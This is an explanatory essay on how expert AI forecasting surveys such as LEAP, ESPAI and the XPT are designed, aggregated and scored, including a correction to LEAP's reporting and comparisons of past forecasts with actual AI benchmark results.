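Anna is almost sure that progress will be moderate, but she expects the panel to disagree about it afterwards. Her expected share is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50%, or 23%. Bob is less sure what will happen but thinks the outcome will be obvious to everyone, so his expected share equals his probability. If every panelist thought like Anna, the institute would have reported a 23% chance of something they all considered only 10% likely.

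It isn't even clear that Bob should answer 23%, since he is certain that the share will be either 0% or 100%. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* compares the survey to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might sensibly answer 100%, and someone who thinks it 49% likely might answer 0%. The best answer depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities, which is 51% for the first person. If LEAP penalised absolute error instead, that person's best answer would be 100%.

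Bouchard raised the difference between vote shares and probabilities in November 2025. A co-author of the report at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, citing the work on reciprocal scoring. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked through the mistake and discussed it with the institute. By 2 December the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, and it made the same change to its announcement.

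The correction describes the question accurately, but we still don't know what the answers mean. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages and ended without a reminder of the task. At least one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted to misreading it, and titotal suspects that many others gave their probability of rapid progress instead. The 23% is probably a mixture of vote shares and probabilities.

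People who answered the question as written will often have given a share higher than the probability they would give. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose rapid progress if it happens and 13 to choose it if it doesn't. The expected number of votes is about 21, or 37% of the panel. (titotal gives 20, a small arithmetic error.) The original summary may therefore have made experts seem more confident of rapid progress than they were.

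Ezra Karger defended asking experts to predict the panel's judgment. Even if a stubborn panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, he argued, it is useful to hear what that person expects their peers to say, and researchers can reward the answer for accuracy. This is a good reason to include the question, but readers can't tell from one number whether it reflects a belief about AI or about the panel. titotal recommends asking people for the probability of each scenario, then asking which one the panel is most likely to choose, or how many panelists will agree if progress really is rapid. The institute could score the questions about the panel, and readers would also learn what the experts think about AI. Karger also said the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report.

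### The complaint about the three scenarios

The correction doesn't address Bouchard's original complaint. Even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists could not choose "none of these". Bouchard thinks this may have made a high level of progress look like the minimum and pulled everyone's answers upwards.

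The report's author replied that panelists only had to pick the scenario that *best matched* events, so someone who expected AI to stagnate could choose "slow". The author agreed to add this qualification to the results, and also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This suggests that any description of slow progress would have seemed too ambitious to some panelists and too modest to others.

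The reply shows that a pessimist had an option to choose, but it doesn't rule out that the list affected everyone else's answers. Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI barely improves. The institute can correctly describe the 23% as a share of votes without knowing whether it would have been lower had the list included that scenario.

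## Combining many answers into one

In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,714 people each gave three numbers about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Most readers saw only one number, the year 2047. To get that year, Grace and colleagues removed faulty answers, fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. They could reasonably have done any of these steps differently.

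Adamczewski reanalyzed the same data in 2024 using many of the alternatives. His preferred analysis gives 2073. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced his report and open-source code that lets anyone try other choices. Before that, repeating the analysis meant running a set of notebooks by hand in an undocumented order.

### Drawing a curve through three points

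Grace and colleagues first removed answers in which the probabilities fell over time, such as a 50% chance of an event by 2033 but only a 30% chance by 2043. They also removed the same people's other answers if those added up to exactly 100%, because the respondents had probably been dividing 100% among the three dates. Together with incomplete and non-numerical answers, these exclusions came to just under 8% of the 17,793 answers. The researchers kept answers of "never" and set the date 100 million years away. The 2022 analysis had instead used the largest number of years that anyone else had entered.

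The next step was to turn each person's three points into a curve. This isn't necessary for reporting what one group said about one date, but half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and half gave years for fixed probabilities, and we can't average a probability with a year. The dates also differ between rounds, since "in ten years" meant 2032 in one round and 2033 in the next. They differ between questions too, because AI Impacts asked about HLMI in 40 years but full automation of labor (FAOL) in 50, an old mistake that it kept for consistency with earlier rounds.

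The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues used has two adjustable numbers. One stretches the curve along the calendar and the other changes its shape. That is enough to make it pass through two points, but usually not three, so the computer looks for the curve with the smallest total error. If *p* is the probability a respondent gave and *q* is the curve's value at the same date, two ways to measure the error are:

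- Squared error: the sum of (*p* − *q*)² over the three points.
- Log loss: minus the sum of *p* × ln *q* + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *q*) over the three points.

Grace and colleagues used squared error to fit curves to the answers, which Adamczewski thinks was a mistake. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The difference is only about 10 percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by 777 and removes nearly all of the respondent's doubt. Squared error treats 99.98% as about equally far from 90% as 80% is. Under log loss, measured from the best possible fit, 99.98% is about fourteen times worse than 80%.

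In the worst cases, the fitted curve passed exactly through two of a respondent's points and missed the third completely. The missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one. Adamczewski estimates that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. He tried log loss, then other families of curves, and finally a flexible type of his own that always passes through all three points. (The mathematics behind these flexible curves is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves.)

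None of this made much difference to the combined forecast. Most of the fits were acceptable, but some were bad, and Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why they didn't matter more. Averaging may be part of the reason, since changing one person's probability from 90% to 99.98% moves the average of 1,714 people by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The flexible curves are still better because they don't contradict what people wrote, but the bad fits are not a good reason to distrust the 2047 date.

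### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Suppose five researchers put the chance of some event at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. There are three common ways to combine their answers:

- The *arithmetic mean of probabilities* is (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*. Here it is 66.1% divided by 5, or 13.2%.
- The *median* is the middle answer once we put them in order, which is 5%.
- For the *geometric mean of odds*, we turn each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root: *G* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*). Then we turn the result back into a probability, *G* / (1 + *G*). The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is about 0.036, which gives 3.5%.

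So the same five people can support a headline of 13%, 5% or 3.5%. Changing one answer at a time shows where the differences come from:

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Lowest answer becomes 0.001% | 13.2% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Highest answer becomes 99% | 23.0% | 5% | 8.2% |
| Lowest answer becomes 0% | 13.2% | 5% | 0% |

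The highest answers dominate the arithmetic mean, as they did for ESPAI's extinction question, and the lowest barely affect it. But skeptics who say one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand disagree by a factor of a hundred, and someone who takes both answers seriously will want that difference to affect the result. The geometric mean of odds reflects it, and gives very low answers as much influence as very high ones. The median stays at 5% however extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

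The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the researchers update on new evidence before or after we combine their answers. Suppose all five read a report and agree that it doubles the odds. If we take the arithmetic mean of their updated probabilities, we get 19.3%. If we take the arithmetic mean of their old probabilities and then double the odds, we get 23.4%. This difference seems wrong when they all agree on how much the report should change the odds. Either way, the geometric mean of odds gives 6.7% and the median gives 9.5%.

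There is also a good argument for the arithmetic mean. If each of the five researchers relies on a different theory, and exactly one of the theories is right, with each equally likely to be it, then the probability of the event is the average of their five answers. Disagreement about AI is partly like this. But the researchers have also read many of the same papers, so their answers are partly noisy readings of the same evidence, which the arithmetic mean handles less well. On forecasting platforms, where questions resolve fairly soon, the geometric mean of odds has tended to score better than the arithmetic mean, but nobody can yet make that comparison for forecasts about 2100.

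The choice of averaging method matters most when people fall into two camps. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the skeptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. For one person with each view, the arithmetic mean is about 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, and neither is close to what either person thinks.

### When someone answers 0% or 100%

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds 0%, even if a thousand other people said 50%, because multiplying anything by odds of zero gives zero. A single answer of 100% makes the result 100%, and if the group includes both, the result is undefined. Such answers aren't rare, and the XPT had seven answers of 0% for AI extinction.

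The problem is much worse in ESPAI. Many respondents entered 0% or 100%, and for nearly every year that Adamczewski looked at, many of the fitted curves were also so close to 0 or 1 that a computer would round them to exactly 0 or 1. Computers store numbers near zero far more finely than numbers near one. A probability of one in a billion billion stays above zero, but a probability that much below 1 gets rounded up to exactly 1, so high answers would have had an unfair advantage.

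An analyst can get around this by capping the extremes, which statisticians call *winsorizing*. With a cap at 1%, for example, every answer below 1% becomes 1% and every answer above 99% becomes 99%. But the result then depends on the cap, and the analyst can't work out from the answers which cap to use. If the most skeptical of our five researchers had answered 0%, the geometric mean of odds would be 5.4% with a cap at 1%, 3.5% with a cap at 0.1%, 2.2% with a cap at 0.01%, and 0.9% with a cap at one in a million.

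For this reason Adamczewski doesn't cap answers for his headline figure, but he does use capping to interpret the arithmetic mean. On the ESPAI data, the arithmetic mean roughly matches a geometric mean of odds with every answer capped at 10% and 90%. He considers those caps extreme, since AI Impacts had asked half the respondents for their 10% and 90% dates. It would be strange to ask people when something will be 90% likely and then treat any higher probability as too extreme to believe. But people who say 0% or 100% about the next fifty years of technology are often overconfident, so some capping is probably reasonable, whether done explicitly or through the arithmetic mean.

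### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

A timeline survey produces a curve of probability by year for each person, so we can combine the answers in two ways. We can pick a year, such as 2050, and combine everyone's probabilities for that year, or pick a probability, such as 50%, and combine the years in which people's curves reach it. ESPAI's published dates come from the first method, using the arithmetic mean.

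Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few enormous answers determine most of the result. In the half of the 2023 sample that named years, the median wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years and the average was about 784,000 years. A single "never", counted as 100 million years, adds more than 58,000 years to the average of 1,714 people's answers.

The median curve is the same whether we combine the probabilities for a given year or the years for a given probability. If more than half of the curves have reached 30% by 2050, then the median probability for 2050 is above 30%, and the median year for reaching 30% is before 2050. Adamczewski prefers the median mainly for this convenience, and rates his confidence that it improves on the arithmetic mean as "very low".

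The two rules give curves of different shapes. If three forecasters are each certain of a different date (2035, 2050 and 2100), the mean curve rises to 33% in 2035, 67% in 2050 and 100% in 2100. The median curve stays at 0% until 2050 and then jumps to 100%. The mean turns disagreement between people into uncertainty in the combined forecast, but the median removes most of it, so the result can look far more confident than such different opinions justify.

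The ESPAI curves show a milder version of this. On all the questions where Adamczewski compares the two rules, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. For FAOL by 2040 or 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which pulled the mean above the median. By 2500, most curves are close to 100%, but a minority of doubters pulls the mean below the median. Using the original method, Adamczewski finds that the combined forecast for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843. That date mainly reflects the share of respondents who thought full automation would take an extremely long time or never happen.

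The mean can also err in the opposite direction from the median. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research showing that the average of several well-calibrated people's forecasts is not itself well calibrated. It is generally too spread out, because averaging dilutes the information each person has.

### One date for tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues reported HLMI and FAOL separately. Adamczewski combined them into one forecast because he considered them two ways of asking about the same thing. More than twice as many people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight.

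| Forecast | Curves | Combining rule | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Gamma | Arithmetic mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only | Gamma | Arithmetic mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116.)

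The merged 50% date is 26 years later than the familiar HLMI forecast. Merging accounts for nearly all of that difference. When Adamczewski analyses the two questions separately, he says, his curves and rule give 50% dates very similar to the original ones.

The merged 80% date, however, is seven years earlier than the date for HLMI alone, even though he added a group of people who expected everything to happen later. Merging by itself can't explain this. In 2110 the original curves are at 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL, so their arithmetic mean is 65%. His merged median has already reached 80% by 2103. His choice of rule therefore raises the forecast probability for the early twenty-second century by at least 15 percentage points.

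Adamczewski's argument for merging is mostly practical. He expects readers to remember one number whatever the survey's organisers do, and if they can choose between 2047 and 2116, they will choose the one that suits them. Writers who cite the survey mostly choose HLMI. He also notes that Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which are 17 years apart for HLMI. Someone who objects in principle to merging answers to different wordings should want four separate forecasts, and nobody publishes those as the headline result.

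One argument against merging the answers is that it produces a date hardly anyone gave. A reader who sees "2073" will picture a typical researcher who expects full automation around then, but the answers mostly show that researchers expect it much sooner when asked about tasks and much later when asked about occupations. It also seems likely that some respondents misread one of the two wordings. If so, the answers to that wording are less trustworthy, and averaging them with the others doesn't remove the error.

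Equal weighting is hard to justify too. Grace and colleagues report that AI Impacts' indirect question, about progress in respondents' own subfields, gave a median projection of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. It covers single areas of AI, so it isn't quite the same question. But if we are merging different routes to roughly the same event, there is a case for including it, which would move the combined date earlier again.

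Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement. Merging seems better than quoting 2047 alone, which gives the FAOL answers no weight. Giving both dates is more informative than either, but harder to remember.

Grace and colleagues kept the gamma curves, the arithmetic mean and the two separate dates in the journal version of their paper, published in October 2025. They had registered their analysis in advance, which is a good reason not to switch. Many rules for combining answers are defensible, so an analyst who chooses one after seeing the data can move the headline estimate by decades, perhaps without noticing the temptation.

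### Giving accurate people more weight

All of these rules count every respondent equally. If some people are better forecasters than others, an organiser could give their answers more weight. Reporting only superforecasters' answers is a crude version of this, because it gives full weight to people with a good record and none to anyone else.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a more systematic method, called the *classical model*, which analysts have used in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanic risk. Alongside the real questions, experts answer a set of test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the true answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The analyst then computes two scores:

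- *Calibration* measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated probabilities. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
- *Information* measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. An expert who says that a city has between one and a billion inhabitants is safe but useless.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff gets no weight. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

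The calibration score falls steeply as an expert's ranges miss the truth more often. With twenty test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the truth about eighteen times. An expert whose ranges contain it eighteen times, with one miss too high and one too low, scores 1. An expert whose ranges contain it fourteen times scores about 0.1, and one whose ranges contain it eight times scores about one in a million. Information scores vary much less, so one or two well-calibrated experts often get most of the weight.

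Supporters point out that weighted forecasts usually beat a plain average on test questions. Part of this advantage is expected, because the analyst chose the weights using those same questions. When researchers set the weights using some of the test questions and check them on the rest, the advantage usually shrinks, and critics have found that it sometimes disappears. Relying on one or two people also loses part of the benefit of asking a group, because one person's blind spot can distort the combined forecast.

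For AI, it is also hard to find test questions that resemble the real ones. We could ask experts about next year's benchmark scores or chip sales, but it isn't clear that those who answer correctly are better at predicting when HLMI will arrive, let alone at judging the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that short-range accuracy in the XPT didn't correlate with beliefs about existential risk, so weighting participants by accuracy would on average have left the combined risk estimates roughly unchanged.

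*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* provides a little evidence on shorter-range AI questions. It compares the AI forecasts of some of LEAP's public participants with accuracy scores that the Forecasting Research Institute had for them from other studies. Less accurate participants tended to expect faster progress in drug discovery, mathematics and self-driving taxis, but slower growth in AI investment and in the use of AI companions. All the correlations were weak. Weighting by accuracy would have moved these forecasts slightly, and not all in the same direction.

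None of the headline results from ESPAI, the XPT or LEAP use Cooke's weights. The XPT reports separate medians for superforecasters and each kind of expert. On its shorter-range questions, the median forecast was more accurate than the individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation, a large gain for a method that needs no information about forecasters' skill.

LEAP also reports medians. Panelists usually give three values for a quantity, which they think it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, and the Forecasting Research Institute takes the median of each. The "median expert" in its reports therefore combines numbers that may come from different people, such as the forecast that AI will assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030 and the 25% chance that the figure will be 9% or lower.

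For questions where the answers have to add up to 100%, LEAP switches to the arithmetic mean. Suppose three panelists assign probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress. The first gives 60%, 30% and 10%, the second gives 10%, 60% and 30%, and the third gives 30%, 10% and 60%. The median for each scenario is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%. The means are 33.3% each and add up to 100%. LEAP's 23% for the rapid scenario was a mean, and the median answer was 20%.

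LEAP is better placed than the other projects to try performance weighting because many of its questions will resolve within a few years and its panelists already give ranges rather than single numbers. By the end of the project, the institute should be able to test whether panelists who did well on early questions also do well on later ones.

### How far apart the answers were

Every rule for combining answers leaves out how much people disagreed, so a combined forecast needs some measure of spread beside it. The measure most common in research papers is the *95% confidence interval*, which shows how precisely a sample estimates an average but not how much the people in the sample differ.

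In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the chance of HLMI within twenty years at 34.7% on average. With around 850 answers, typically about 30 points from the mean, the confidence interval for that average would be roughly 33% to 37%. Yet 15% of these respondents answered 4% or less, and another 15% answered 75% or more. If AI Impacts had surveyed four times as many people with the same mix of opinions, the interval would be half as wide, but the disagreement would be just as large.

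Grace and colleagues drew such an interval around their combined curves, and it was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They warn in the caption that the narrowing reflects the larger sample, not closer agreement among researchers. They also plotted a random selection of individual curves, which gives an impression of the disagreement without measuring it.

Confidence intervals matter more when the group is small. The XPT's AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and Grace and colleagues quote a confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for that median. A different set of thirty AI experts with the same general outlook could easily have given a median of 1% or 8%.

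LEAP's reports include several kinds of range, and it is easy to mistake one for another. These are the ranges that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives for the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, where the median forecast was 18%:

| What the range describes | Range |
|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' central estimates (disagreement) | 9% to 30% |
| Medians of the experts' own 25% and 75% values (a typical expert's uncertainty) | 9% to 28% |
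| Middle half of everyone's forecasts pooled into one distribution (both together) | 7.3% to 34.6% |

The ranges are similar for this question, but they can differ. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts see a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, if it arrives before 2100. Those dates describe a typical expert's uncertainty. Readers could easily mistake them for the range of experts' best guesses, which might be much wider or narrower.

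Adamczewski drops the confidence interval from his charts and instead shades the middle half of individual answers. He first tried shading the middle 95%, but it covered almost the whole chart. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and the middle half of answers for that year runs from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the combined forecast is 80%, and the middle half runs from 25% to 100%.

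Some of that width comes from differences in the questions people were asked rather than from disagreement between them. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to answer about either tasks or occupations, and to name either years or probabilities. The merged sample combines all these answers, so two researchers with the same beliefs could end up at opposite ends of the shaded area. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might prefer to say that expert opinion on the date is "undefined or unstable", rather than that experts disagree about it.

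## How accurate the forecasts have been

When the middle half of respondents' answers for a single year runs from 1% to 60%, some respondents must be badly wrong, but reanalysing the survey can't show which. We need to compare forecasts with what happened, and this is now possible for some forecasts about AI. Most of these concern test scores, and a few date back sixty years.

### Scoring a forecast

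AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the XPT, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, and domain experts had given 8.6%. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so 0 is the best score and 1 the worst. The superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts scored 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

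One bad score proves little, because something with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and we need many forecasts to test this.

Two well-calibrated forecasters can differ in accuracy. Suppose six of twenty events happen. Anna gives all twenty a 30% chance. Bob gives ten of them a 50% chance, and five of those happen. He gives the other ten a 10% chance, and one of those happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Anna's average Brier score is 0.21 and Bob's is a better 0.17, because Bob could partly tell which events were coming. Metaculus, a forecasting website, saw this difference in a contest between AI programs and professional forecasters. The best program and the professionals were both well calibrated, but the professionals were more accurate because they gave higher probabilities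 to the events that happened.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Anyone can get a nearly perfect score by forecasting that the sun will rise, so comparing two people's scores is fair only if they answered the same questions.

### Forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s

In Gordon and Helmer's 1964 Delphi study at RAND, the panel's median date for a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150 was about 1990. To count as understanding the test, the machine had to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. No program came close in 1990, and language models started doing well on such tests only in the 2020s, so the panel's date was about thirty years too early.

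RAND's experts also expected automatic translation in the 1970s and widespread household robots by the late 1980s. Fluent machine translation arrived in the 2010s, and robots that can do general housework are still uncommon. The experts did better on computing that mostly involved moving records. They expected shops to have direct links to banks to check credit by the mid-1970s, and card networks were building such links by then.

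About fifteen people made these forecasts. Their misses aren't independent, because the misses all came from the same mistake of underestimating how hard it is for a machine to handle language or the physical world.

Donald Michie's poll of about 1972 gave 67 computer scientists a choice of 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years until computers showed intelligence at an adult human level. Almost nobody chose 5 or 10, and the rest split roughly evenly between the other three answers. Those who said 20 years were wrong. The 50-year answer pointed to about 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, but no system then could match an adult across the full range of mental tasks. Those who said "more than 50 years" were right, although their answer covered any later date. Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual takeover by machines. About half of those who replied called it negligible and most of the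 others called it substantial, but neither answer can be scored yet.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. Over a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years after they were made. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts', which suggests that expertise in AI doesn't help people predict when human-level AI will arrive.

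AI Impacts found in 2016 that this second conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, and one of its labels was "expert authority". An AI researcher who built a model to get a date would have counted as a "non-expert". So their paper gives no evidence either way on whether experts predict better.

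The clustering around twenty years doesn't depend on that column, so the correction doesn't affect it. If a breakthrough has a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year, the correct median forecast is always twenty years away, however long we have already waited. The clustering therefore doesn't prove that AI forecasts are worthless, although people often cite it as proof. It does mean that most of the early predictions with near dates failed, and it is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who predicts twenty years without giving an argument.

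### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question. The two benchmarks that attracted the most attention were MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from high school to postgraduate level.

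*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, up from 6.9% when they were asked, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress on a video-recognition test was somewhat faster than they expected, and progress on recognising images altered to fool the AI was somewhat slower.

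The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Steinhardt had set the deadline one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of far too low. The forecasters were still overconfident, since they had left almost no room for a jump of that size.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made the misses look worse but doesn't fully account for them. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

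Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, and he registered his own forecasts for the following year. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, a strong performance, though on only two results. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, even though they could read his published forecast and had an extra month.

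He ranked the XPT's AI experts below himself and Metaculus, and the XPT's superforecasters below the experts. The ranking was provisional because the XPT had asked about 2024, so he had to use Metaculus' latest forecasts for that year in place of real results. But one of the superforecasters' forecasts already looked bad. In the XPT's first stage, they had given a 5% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would be above 55%, and AI had reached 50% by the time that stage ended.

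Some of these results didn't surprise everyone. One person who took part in both Hypermind and the XPT skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

### The XPT's first 38 results

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

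| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How badly this reflects on the forecasters depends on how closely the four results are linked. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the chance of all four would be about one in 500 by the experts' forecasts and one in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But improvements in language models drove all four. If a single cause decided them all, the chance could be as high as the lowest probability each group gave, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. An outcome with an 8.6% chance would be fairly ordinary bad luck for the experts. If we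 treat each group as one forecaster, the results favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 4 assuming full linkage and 65 assuming independence.

Both groups also expected slow growth in spending on AI training. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates by the research group Epoch. The superforecasters' forecasts implied that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts' by 6% to 20%, while Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. Spending doubles in about seven years at 10% annual growth, and in about a year and a half at 60%. Epoch's figures are also estimates, but anyone who expected spending to grow by only 10% a year would naturally have expected slower progress on benchmarks.

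Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than the educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

The experts lost their advantage on other subjects, including climate technology, where both groups expected too much:

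| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The domain experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, both on these questions and on the AI ones. This made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Experts may simply tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, and AI happened to be the field where optimism made their forecasts more accurate.

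Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts probably did a little better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

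### Mathematics and software since 2024

The largest miss so far is also about mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million reward. In December 2024, ESPAI's respondents gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem like these (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Less than two years after that survey, in September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solves one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

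Other forecasters came closer. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve it, by 2040. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance that it would happen before 2030. The Metaculus question is stricter because the AI has to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof, so it may take years to resolve.

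In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The problem was later revealed to be Navier–Stokes. LEAP panelists with high forecasts often cited the statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. The statement was informative, although it is usually sensible to discount what companies say about their own products.

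Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined LEAP in August 2025, also scored his own forecasts. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take mathematicians hours or days, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86.

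The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar miss on hard programming problems. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast was still much too low, but progress measured on 15 problems will appear to come in large jumps.

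LEAP also asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model can finish 80% of the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes human experts. When the eighth wave of LEAP opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. That was already most of the increase both groups had expected by the end of the year.

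Forecasters who follow AI full-time have had the same trouble. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions the blog's author made in mid-January. By early March, the prediction of the time horizon at a 50% success rate already looked clearly too low.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the faster trend didn't last. He also thought about gains on benchmarks in percentage points, when he should have used ratios for low scores. If a score has risen from 2% to 4%, that suggests a similar advance would take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. Steinhardt's forecasters may have made the same mistake on MATH, where they expected a gain of about six points.

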